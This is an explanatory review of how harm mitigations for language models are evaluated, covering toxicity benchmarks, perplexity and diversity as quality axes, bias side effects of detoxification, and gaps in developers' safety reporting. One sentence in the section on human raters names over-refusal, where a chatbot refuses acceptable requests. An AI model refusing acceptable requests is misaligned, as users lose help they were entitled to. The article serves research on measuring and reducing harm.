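# Evaluating harm mitigations for language models: measuring harm alongside generation quality

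## Why benchmarks measure performance well and harm seldom

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots, translation tools and coding assistants run on such models. A model may cause harm by insulting a reader, leaking someone's home address, making up an accusation against a real person or explaining how to commit a crime to someone who intends to do so. To make such harm less likely, developers can remove harmful material from the training data, train the model further on examples of good behaviour, steer its choice of words as it writes, or add a filter that blocks certain requests and outputs, such as replies containing home addresses. Any such change to the model or the system around it is called a *mitigation*.

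A mitigation can fail, and it can make a model less useful even when it works. For example, a model that refuses every request will never leak an address, but nobody will want to use it. To know what a mitigation has achieved, an evaluator therefore has to measure both harm and text quality, on the system with the mitigation and on the *baseline*, which is the same system without it. For the address filter, the baseline is the same chatbot with the filter switched off.

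Published tests rarely measure harm alongside generation quality. Researchers built most of them to find out which model is best at some task, which explains much of what the field measures and leaves out.

### How a benchmark turns text into a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. MMLU, a well-known one, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects, and the score is the share of right answers. In a *generation benchmark*, the model writes free text or code, such as summaries of 500 news articles or fixes for bugs in real software.

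The evaluator gives the model a list of N prompts, x₁ to x_N, and collects the outputs, y₁ to y_N. Each prompt and its output then go to a *scorer*, s, which can be a rule, a classifier, a person or a *judge model* (a second language model that does the grading). The scorer returns a number, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the benchmark score is the average:

S = [s(x₁, y₁) + s(x₂, y₂) + … + s(x_N, y_N)] / N

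This formula can measure harm as well as performance. If the scorer returns 1 whenever a summary contains a made-up accusation against a named person, the same 500 summaries yield a harm rate. Each such score is an *axis*. The share of accurate summaries is a *quality axis* because it measures how well the model does its task. The share with a false accusation is a *harm axis*, which measures one named harm alongside the quality scores.

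A hypothetical example shows why quality and harm should be scored separately. Suppose the baseline model writes 410 accurate summaries out of 500 (82%) and puts a false accusation into 30 of them (6%). The developer then instructs the model to leave out any claim about a crime unless the article states it twice. Accurate summaries fall to 385 (77%) and false accusations to 5 (1%). The mitigation has reduced both by 25, a trade-off a newspaper may well accept. But averaging quality and harmlessness into one grade would hide this change, because the baseline would score (82 + 94) / 2 = 88 and the mitigated model (77 + 99) / 2 = 88.

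### What makes harm the harder thing to score

Benchmarks are well suited to measuring performance. A mathematics problem has an agreed answer, and a program either passes its tests or does not. The same test works for every model, wherever people will use the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that reduces performance to a single score, with the top scorer counting as the state of the art. Leaderboards make this a public contest, and developers benefit from leading it. Performance benchmarks have problems too, such as test questions leaking into the training data, but people seldom disagree about which results are better.

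Harm is hard to benchmark partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, an early and broad survey from DeepMind, pointed out that people hold different views of what makes speech unacceptably toxic. Someone has to decide whose view sets the threshold, and that is a political question before it is a technical one. Safety scores also differ in what they measure. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued the metrics of published safety benchmarks and found that a "safety score" can mean keeping a secret in one benchmark and a weighted measure of medical safety in another. A higher refusal score can even be good in one benchmark and bad in another, because some metrics count refusals of harmful requests and others count refusals of harmless ones. Of the 210 safety benchmarks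 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where the levels lie.

The second difficulty is that harm depends on context. Yu and colleagues observe that the knowledge that lets a model tutor a chemistry student can also help someone who intends harm, so a better model can be more dangerous. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that a fairness metric that works for a hiring tool may not apply to clinical diagnosis. There may therefore be no single fairness test that a benchmark could apply to every model.

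Many harms are also rare. Yu and colleagues estimate that in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 1 query in 17 involves sexual content, 1 in 127 violence and extremism, 1 in 700 hate and toxicity, and 1 in 2,000 self-harm. If a model mishandled one self-harm query in fifty, an evaluator sampling ordinary traffic would need about 100,000 queries to find a single failure, and several million to tell with any confidence whether a mitigation had halved the rate.

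Benchmark designers get around this by deliberately writing harmful prompts. This is sensible, but a failure rate of 2% on 500 hand-written prompts applies only to those prompts and doesn't measure how often real users encounter the harm. Such pass-or-fail rates are the main or only metric in 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%). Yu and colleagues recommend calling them observed frequencies, because "probability" suggests that someone has calculated the risk in actual use.

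Harm is also more expensive to score than performance. A computer can check a multiple-choice answer at almost no cost, but deciding whether a paragraph demeans a group of people, or whether advice about medicines would hurt somebody, takes a human reader or a judge model, and either can be wrong. Much of the harm also happens outside the text. A fraudulent email does its damage when the recipient clicks the link, but the scorer sees only the email. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

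These difficulties affect some harms more than others. Stanford HAI notes that any chatbot can be tested in much the same way for whether it refuses dangerous requests or resists attempts to trick it, yet developers vary widely in whether and how they report such results. The difficulty of measurement therefore cannot fully explain why benchmarks seldom measure harm.

### What developers report

Two tables in Stanford HAI's AI Index show the imbalance. For each of seven prominent models, they list which of nine capability benchmarks and which of nine responsible-AI benchmarks the developer reported. The capability benchmarks include MMLU, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). The responsible-AI benchmarks include BBQ, which tests for social bias in answers to questions, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which test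 whether a model complies with harmful requests.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers filled 36 of the 63 cells in the capability table and 5 of the 63 in the other. The two earlier editions of the Index had reported the same gap.

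According to Stanford HAI, laboratories do test for harm: they run internal evaluations, do alignment testing and employ red teams (people who attack a system to find its weak points). But they rarely publish results on shared tests that outsiders can compare. The tables also cover only nine benchmarks, so a developer that uses a different bias test, or a better one of its own, leaves an empty cell. Some of the nine are only loosely about harm. SimpleQA, for example, consists of short factual questions and could be classed as a performance benchmark. The tables are therefore good evidence that developers do not use a common measure of harm, but weaker evidence about how much testing they do.

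*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The documentation for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 stood out for its long safety sections, which covered outside red teaming, cybersecurity tests and studies of deception.

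A larger study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. It graded the reporting on seven kinds of social impact, including bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, privacy and environmental effects. A grade of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

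That contrast probably makes the third parties look better than they should. Reuel and colleagues found the outside work by searching for evaluations of each impact, so a paper with nothing about bias was unlikely to be in the sample on bias, whereas a release report with nothing about bias earned a 0. The grades also measure whether a developer reported an evaluation and in what detail, but not how good the evaluation was, so a badly designed test with full documentation could earn a 3. Still, neither objection is a reason to think the 0.77 should be higher.

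Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined. Meta reported bias evaluations in some depth for OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Across all developers, the average grade for bias fell from about 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, when the sample included only eleven models.

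The decline in environmental reporting is the better evidence of motive, because developers used to publish these figures and so know how to produce them. For privacy, Reuel and colleagues think reliable methods are still lacking. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit organisations that build models. One, from a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that firms concentrate on toxicity because it is part of their corporate risk models, while bias and unequal performance between groups threaten their reputation less. That would explain why sensitive content is the best reported of the seven impacts. Ten interviews, with few people from outside Europe and North America, cannot establish how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that the commercial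 incentive to measure harm applies mainly to harms that embarrass a company.

### Many tests, few in common use

Harm is seldom measured even though many tests for it exist. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) counted 102 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and February 2024. It also examined the top 50 entries on 12 March 2024 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users vote between pairs of anonymous models. These entries belonged to 31 distinct model releases. Developers reported some safety evaluation for 24 of the 31, but all the releases together used only 12 of the open datasets, and 7 of the 12 were used just once. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, was used for 16 releases, and no other dataset was used for more than five. Thirteen of the 24 safety evaluations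 relied at least partly on the developers' own undisclosed data, including three that relied on it entirely.

The supply of benchmarks has grown since those figures were collected. Röttger and colleagues had counted 144 datasets by December 2024, the review by Yu and colleagues covers 210 benchmarks, and Solanke's catalogue covers 195. These counts use different inclusion rules, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the supply is growing. The sources also disagree about the trend: Röttger and colleagues recorded more new datasets in 2024 than in 2023, while Solanke found that publication peaked in 2023 and fell by 18% the next year. The newer evidence on how much the benchmarks are used agrees with the older evidence. Solanke places only 7 of the 195 benchmarks in a "Popular" tier, which requires being a community standard or having a strong citation record, and classes the code repositories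 of 137 as stale. Solanke, whose catalogue is a single-author preprint, concludes that the field suffers from fragmentation rather than scarcity.

Researchers have written hundreds of tests for harm. The first gap is therefore a shortage of results for the models people actually use, on tests that several developers share.

### A ranking is not a test of a mitigation

Even if developers closed that gap and reported a full set of harm scores for every model, an engineer would still lack the information she needs to choose a mitigation. Most harm benchmarks rank finished models, like the performance benchmarks that researchers modelled them on. For example, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, scored 24 released models. It could show which models were safest on its tests, but not which of the developers' measures had made them safe.

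A leaderboard might show that model A produces a certain harm in 4% of its outputs and model B in 9%. Model A's developer may have done nothing about the harm because the model started at 4%, thanks to cleaner data, while model B's developer may have reduced the rate from 30%. A reader who used the leaderboard to choose a mitigation would then copy the wrong developer. Both rates are correct and useful for deciding which model to buy, but measuring a mitigation's effect requires comparing two versions of the same system, and the leaderboard has only one row per system.

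In a short section on risk assessment tools, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that these tools measure how far a harm might reach and are also critical for judging mitigations: "have they truly reduced the likelihood or severity of a given risk?" They noted that benchmarks or assessment frameworks then existed for only some of the risks in their survey.

Researchers could often use the prompts and scorers of an ordinary harm benchmark to measure a mitigation's effect, but they would also need to run the benchmark on the baseline model. For many models, only the developer can do this. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that few people outside the laboratories have access to a raw model, so only a few researchers can assess its risks or test early mitigations. People who use a commercial chatbot through its public interface get a model with mitigations already in place, and they usually can't turn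 them off.

Five years later, people still have to ask for a comparison with a baseline. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper on models whose weights anyone can download, proposes a safety checklist for developers. One box is for having compared the model's safety properties with those of the base model. Another is for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has got worse. It would be progress if developers ticked these boxes, but a tick does not show how large the difference is, and the template makes quantitative safety benchmarks optional.

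The range of things an evaluator measures matters because a mitigation can reduce its target harm and increase another. Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2021 that methods for making language models less toxic had also biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. Those methods would have looked successful if evaluators had measured only toxicity. Two teams, Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, found the side effect by comparing detoxified models with the originals on more than toxicity.

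## What the first systematic comparisons of mitigations found

The first systematic comparisons of mitigations dealt with toxic text and social bias, and were mostly done between 2020 and 2023. Researchers applied several mitigations separately to the same language model and scored each version against the original. Most of the models were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and nearly all were *base models*, which simply continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions or avoid offence. Their toxicity rates are a poor guide to those of a current chatbot, but the experiments still show which side effects each kind of measurement detects.

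### Scoring toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts

Most of the toxicity comparisons follow the protocol of *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 sentences from web pages, in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A classifier, Perspective API, then gives each continuation a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the text is toxic. Toxic here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. An insult that scores 0.9 is therefore not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6.

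Two statistics summarise the scores. For the *expected maximum toxicity*, the evaluator takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over all prompts. The *probability of toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Here is a made-up case with three prompts and only four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest score | Any score of 0.5 or more? |
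|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.11 | 0.11 | No |
| C | 0.20, 0.45, 0.31, 0.12 | 0.45 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.11 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.39, and the probability of toxicity is 1/3, or 33%. If a mitigation lowers the 0.62 to 0.48 and changes nothing else, the probability of toxicity drops to zero, but the expected maximum only drops to 0.35. Reporting both statistics makes it easier to see when a mitigation has merely pushed a few scores below the cutoff.

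Only one of the 12 continuations in the example is toxic (8%), far below the 33%. The probability of toxicity grows with the number of continuations per prompt, because each one is another chance of a toxic result. With harmless prompts, the small version of GPT-2 had a probability of toxicity of 0.48. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure over 25 continuations, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

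### How the mitigations work

Developers can filter the training data by scoring every document with a toxicity classifier, discarding those above some threshold and training the model on the rest. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), a variant that takes less compute, continues training an existing model on clean documents only.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. The system generates several continuations, a classifier scores each for toxicity, and the user sees either the least toxic one or the first with a low enough score.

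Decoding-time steering changes the probabilities from which the model draws each token. In PPLM, the method of *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a small classifier reads the model's internal state, and the system repeatedly nudges that state towards less toxic text as the model writes. DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, proposed, uses two additional models: an "expert" trained on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. For each candidate token x, the new probability is proportional to

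P(x) × [P⁺(x) / P⁻(x)]^α

where P is the original model's probability, P⁺ the expert's and P⁻ the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 2, the value in the main experiments, a token that the anti-expert makes twice as likely as the expert does keeps only a quarter of its original weight.

Gehman and colleagues tried several of these methods on GPT-2. Banning a list of swearwords reduced the probability of toxicity on harmless prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, while DAPT reduced it to 0.23 and PPLM to 0.17. However, PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it. By the same arithmetic as before, plain GPT-2 could have scored as low as 0.23 with 10 continuations. Some of PPLM's apparent advantage therefore comes from the smaller number of continuations.

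### Perplexity as a measure of quality

The main results in *RealToxicityPrompts* concern toxicity alone, with a check on the quality of the detoxified models in an appendix. That check used *perplexity*, which became the standard quality axis in this research. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(xₙ)] / n )

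where p(xₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower is better. Some papers report the exponent instead, under the name *loss*.

Evaluators use perplexity to measure two different things. They can compute the mitigated model's perplexity on human-written text, which shows whether it still predicts ordinary language. Or they can use a separate, usually larger, model to compute the perplexity of the mitigated model's output, as a rough measure of fluency. Liu and colleagues did the latter. They also measured diversity by counting the distinct word sequences in the 25 continuations, relative to their length. These are their results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 harmless prompts. GeDi is another steering method that uses a smaller second model.

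| Mitigation | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity of output | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| DAPT | 0.36 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.19 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.13 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The full version of DExperts beats both GeDi and the version of DExperts without an expert on every axis. Those two look like good mitigations on toxicity alone, but their perplexity scores suggest that they damage the text considerably.

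Higher perplexity does not always mean that people find the text less fluent. DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, yet people who compared its continuations with those of plain GPT-2 rated the two equally fluent. A steered model picks words to which the scoring model assigns low probability, and those words can still be good English.

### What human raters saw and what they missed

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) combined the methods and measured much more. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained additional versions on filtered data, with thresholds that kept 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents. Their output filter generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. They chose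 a classifier other than Perspective API so that the same tool would not both filter the output and grade it. They also tested PPLM.

| System | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
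| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The combined methods reduced the best figures from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 0.49 and 0.17, about sixfold and seventeenfold. Judged by these figures alone, the problem would have looked nearly solved.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people judge the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per system. On average, the raters agreed that the mitigations worked, and systems with lower automatic scores generally had lower human scores too. But among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the mitigation got stronger. After the strongest mitigations, most of these high-scoring continuations were false alarms. This is expected of an imperfect classifier, because its mistakes make up more of what it flags when truly toxic text becomes rare.

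The mistakes also followed a pattern. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might mainly teach the model not to mention gay people. The closest equivalent in today's chatbots is over-refusal, where the model refuses acceptable requests.

The same raters noticed almost no loss of quality. The shares of continuations they found comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt differed from the unmitigated model's by at most 1, 4 and 1 percentage points, respectively. Yet the model with the strictest data filter was much worse at predicting text written by people. Its loss on C4 was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. On Wikipedia articles, its loss rose from 2.87 to 3.14 (a rise in perplexity from 17.6 to 23.1). On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the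 last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Some of the increase in loss is intended, since the developer wanted the model to predict insults badly. The loss rose by 0.90 on the documents most likely to be toxic, but it also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic ones, where there was nothing to remove. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, so part of the damage may come from training on less varied text. Raters could hardly have noticed any of this, because they saw only the model's output, not the passages it had become worse at predicting.

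### Losses for particular groups

An average loss can also hide differences between groups. Welbl and colleagues measured the loss separately on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. Before mitigation, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors about equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). After data filtering, the loss rose for both, but more for female actors. Among the ethnic categories, the original model was best at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans, and the loss on those sentences increased the most. So the mitigation introduced a new bias as well as strengthening old ones.

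Filtering also widened an existing gap between dialects. The original model already predicted tweets in African-American English worse than tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English (losses of 5.53 and 4.77), and filtering hurt predictions of the African-American tweets more. When the researchers used such tweets as prompts, Perspective API still gave the filtered model's text higher toxicity scores after the African-American ones, with probabilities of toxicity of 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters found no clear difference. They judged 2% of the continuations toxic for African-American English and 4% for White-aligned English, with standard errors of 3 and 4 points. An evaluator relying on the classifier would have reported that the model's output was biased, when at least part of the difference probably came from bias in the classifier.

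Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested for the same side effect in GPT-2 Medium, using DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. They compared dialects on pairs of tweets with equivalent content, one in African-American English and one in White-aligned English, so that a difference in topic was less likely to explain the result. They also collected harmless tweets that mention minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity words. Stronger mitigation made the disparity worse. Without GeDi, the model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English, and at the strongest GeDi setting shown it was almost 400 times.

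A model with ratios that large is broken, and no developer would release it, so the human evaluation is more useful in practice. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with plain GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect. All the mitigations reduced toxicity but also lowered quality, and the loss was greater for African-American English on every measure: staying on topic, fluency and matching the style of the prompt. The detoxified models tended to change the subject when given a prompt in that dialect. A hundred prompts is a small sample, and part of the general loss of quality probably arose because the researchers had trained the mitigations on comments from news sites and then tested them on tweets.

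The cause is the data that the mitigations learn from. People who label comments for toxicity are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Many truly toxic comments also attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of those groups as signs of toxicity. All four mitigations learn from such labels, directly or through a classifier, so Xu and colleagues expect other methods that rely on these labels to have the same side effect.

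Perplexity revealed the problem for three of the mitigations but could not reveal it for output filtering, because the filter acts after the model has written its text and leaves the model's own predictions unchanged. Welbl and colleagues therefore treated the model and filter as one system. They proved that if a filter lets any given text through with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε) / n. For example, if a filter blocks each text about female actors with a probability of 99%, the loss on texts of 100 tokens can rise by at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046. That is about a sixth of what the strictest data filter added on Wikipedia, even though the system would have almost stopped writing about these women. So although a large difference in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, finding only a small difference does not show that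 a system is fair.

### Mitigations for social bias

When a mitigation targets bias, damage to the model can even look like success. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) tested five mitigations for gender, racial and religious bias on the small version of GPT-2 and on three models of the BERT family, which fill in missing words rather than write continuations. One mitigation trains the model further on sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. Others remove information about a person's gender from the model's internal representations.

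StereoSet, one of their bias tests, gives the model a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete a sentence and measures how often it prefers the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50%. GPT-2 scored 62.7% on gender. The best mitigation reduced this to 56.1%, while training on swapped sentences raised it to 64.0%.

But a model that chose at random would score a perfect 50%, so StereoSet also has a language-modelling score, which measures how often the model rates a sensible completion as more likely than a meaningless one such as "our housekeeper is computer". Meade and colleagues found that mitigations that improved the bias scores often made language modelling worse, so it was hard to tell whether the model had become fairer or just worse at language.

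They also tested the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The mitigations made little difference to GLUE scores, so an evaluator who measured quality only with GLUE would have concluded that debiasing barely affected it. But GLUE scores normally come from models that have had further training on each task, which may repair some of the damage. GLUE also cannot test every mitigation. Self-Debias, which had the best bias results overall, only changes word probabilities while the model generates text, so it has no effect on tasks that don't involve generation.

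*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a study from Meta, compared bias and toxicity tests across many more generative models than earlier work had. It ran six sets of prompts on base models from five families, with up to 175 billion parameters. It then tried mitigations on two of the models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and the conversational model BlenderBot 3 (175 billion). One mitigation put an instruction against bias and toxicity before each prompt. Another, self-debiasing, first asks the model for offensive text, then reduces the probability of the words favoured by that request when the model writes its real answer.

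Which mitigation worked better depended on the model. Self-debiasing reduced harmful output from GPT-2 XL by 46% on average, but increased it from BlenderBot 3 on three of the six sets of prompts. The added instruction reduced harmful output from BlenderBot 3 by 28% on average, but on the harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* it raised GPT-2 XL's share of toxic continuations from 1.66% to 2.15%. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following such instructions. That is plausible, but the two models also had very different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

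The study also measured how harm was distributed across demographic groups, separately from its overall rate. Its bias score is the share of groups for which the evaluators cannot rule out an above-average rate of harmful output. On one set of prompts about minorities, the added instruction lowered BlenderBot 3's toxicity from 19.3% to 17.7% but raised its bias score from 64% to 79%.

Human ratings again differed from the automatic metrics. On the same prompts, self-debiasing almost halved GPT-2 XL's toxicity as scored by the classifier, from 11.9% to 6.3%, but the share of continuations that people called toxic fell only from 20% to 19%. Perplexity matched human ratings no better. The added instruction raised BlenderBot 3's perplexity from 11.0 to 14.4, but raters judged slightly more of its continuations grammatical (29%, up from 27%) and slightly fewer coherent (27%, down from 29%).

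### Toxicity, fluency, diversity and knowledge together

Later work included several aspects of generation quality in its main results. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) wanted a mitigation that developers could apply to any model without adjusting the method for each one. They trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generated text that was likely under the original model but unlikely under the copy. They used this text to briefly train other models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, two open models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each.

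Their toxicity test still uses 25 continuations of 20 tokens, but with newer prompts about social groups and a different classifier. To assess quality, they measured the output's perplexity under Llama 2, the diversity of its wording, and the model's accuracy on MMLU's exam questions. The table shows some of the results. "Strong" and "mild" refer to the higher and lower of the two learning rates they tried, which control how much the extra training changes the model.

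| Model | Mitigation | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity of output | Distinct word pairs | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | None | 0.58 | 8.6 | 0.42 | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 | DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.45 | 9.9 | 0.39 | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 | UniDetox, mild | 0.55 | 9.0 | 0.39 | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 | UniDetox, strong | 0.29 | 7.7 | 0.24 | 36.3% |
| Falcon | None | 0.60 | 10.7 | 0.43 | 39.3% |
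| Falcon | DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.30 | 28.7 | 0.38 | 37.9% |
| Falcon | UniDetox, strong | 0.33 | 7.9 | 0.23 | 34.0% |

Strong UniDetox halved Llama 2's probability of toxicity and improved its perplexity, but it also cut the number of distinct word pairs by more than 40%. The model was repeating itself much more across its continuations. Repetitive, conventional text is easy to predict, so the lower perplexity may reflect duller writing rather than greater fluency. Evaluators need a diversity score to tell which, but diversity is not enough on its own, because a string of random words would score very well on it.

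MMLU can detect lost knowledge, which neither of the other measures can, since a model may still write fluent and varied text after forgetting what it knew. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.3%. The questions have four options, so guessing alone gives 25%, and the model lost about a third of its margin over guessing. The mild version compares poorly, since it lowered accuracy almost as much and hardly reduced toxicity. MMLU is less able to show damage in weak models. GPT-2 XL started at 32%, so even a total loss of knowledge would lower its score by only 7 points.

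Lu and colleagues write that their method gave the best detoxification on all the models, but their own results show DExperts slightly ahead on Falcon, at 0.30 against 0.33. DExperts also kept more diversity and accuracy there, but its perplexity was nearly four times as high. The better method for Falcon therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about fluency or about diversity and accuracy, a tradeoff that a toxicity ranking alone could not have shown.

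Even these four measures would not reveal the harm that Xu and colleagues found. A model could score well on all of them and still change the subject whenever someone writes to it in African-American English, because the exam questions are in standard English and the other scores are averages over all the prompts. To detect that, an evaluator has to prompt the model in each dialect and score the quality of its answers separately for each one.

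## Turning a named harm into something a benchmark can score

Evaluators find only the harms they look for, and words like "toxicity" and "bias" are too vague to determine which outputs count. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) divide measurement into four levels: a broad idea such as stereotyping, an explicit definition of it, an instrument (for a benchmark, the prompts and the scorer), and the resulting measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. Skipping the definition can produce "safety scores" that measure different things.

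To specify a harm axis, an evaluator has to make five decisions, preferably before she sees any results:

1. Who suffers the harm, and how?
2. Which prompts represent the way people will use the model?
3. Which output, or pattern of outputs, counts as the harmful event?
4. Who or what scores it?
5. Which statistic will she report, and where is the threshold for counting something as harmful?

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski and Kirk, 2023) offers a template for recording part of what a benchmark needs to score a harm. Each card explains how a risk could lead to harm and gives examples of prompts and outputs.

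### Choosing a harm and defining it

The survey by Weidinger and colleagues is a good source of candidate harms. It describes 21 risks in six areas and marks each as already observed or only anticipated. The table gives examples from each area and adds where an evaluator would have to look for each harm.

| Risk area | Examples | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Insults, stereotypes, worse performance for some groups | Single outputs for insults, many outputs for the others |
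| Information hazards | Leaking private facts or guessing them correctly | Single outputs |
| Misinformation | Bad medical or legal advice | Single outputs |
| Malicious uses | Scams, disinformation, code for viruses | What people manage to do with the outputs |
| Human-computer interaction | Trusting a human-like chatbot too much | Users' behaviour over time |
| Automation, access and environment | Energy use, worse jobs, damage to creative work | Data centres and the economy |

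The list dates from 2021 and leaves out risks that depend on the application, so anyone evaluating a coding assistant would have to add the risks specific to that use.

A risk area is still much too broad to score. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, identify six characteristics that the designer of a harm benchmark should consider. As questions, they are roughly these:

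- What real effect on people should the score approximate?
- Does the model demean people (a *representational* harm), deprive them of something like a job or a loan (an *allocational* harm), or work less well for them than for others (a lack of *capability fairness*)?
- Can one output do the harm by itself, or does it take many?
- What text comes before the output, what product does it appear in, and what are the norms of the people using it?
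- Is the victim the person the text is about, the reader, the person in whose name the model writes, or society in general?
- Which demographic groups matter, and how does the text refer to them?

The answers can differ completely between two harms that both come under "discrimination, exclusion and toxicity".

### Abusive language in summaries

Suppose a newspaper uses a model to summarise its articles and wants to keep abusive language out of the summaries. Abuse could hurt readers, but the newspaper is mainly concerned about the people in the articles, whom an insult can harm even if they never read it. Perspective API, a popular scorer, is less suitable here because it defines toxicity in terms of readers. Rauh and colleagues found that many benchmarks nevertheless use it to measure harm to the people a text describes.

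The newspaper's own articles are the obvious prompts, but few of them are likely to produce abusive summaries. The evaluator could therefore take 500 articles without insults and 200 that report insults or threats. Imagine that 1 of the 500 summaries is abusive (0.2%) and 12 of the 200 are (6%). If articles that report insults or threats make up 2% of what the newspaper publishes, the rate in actual use is

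0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 6% ≈ 0.32%

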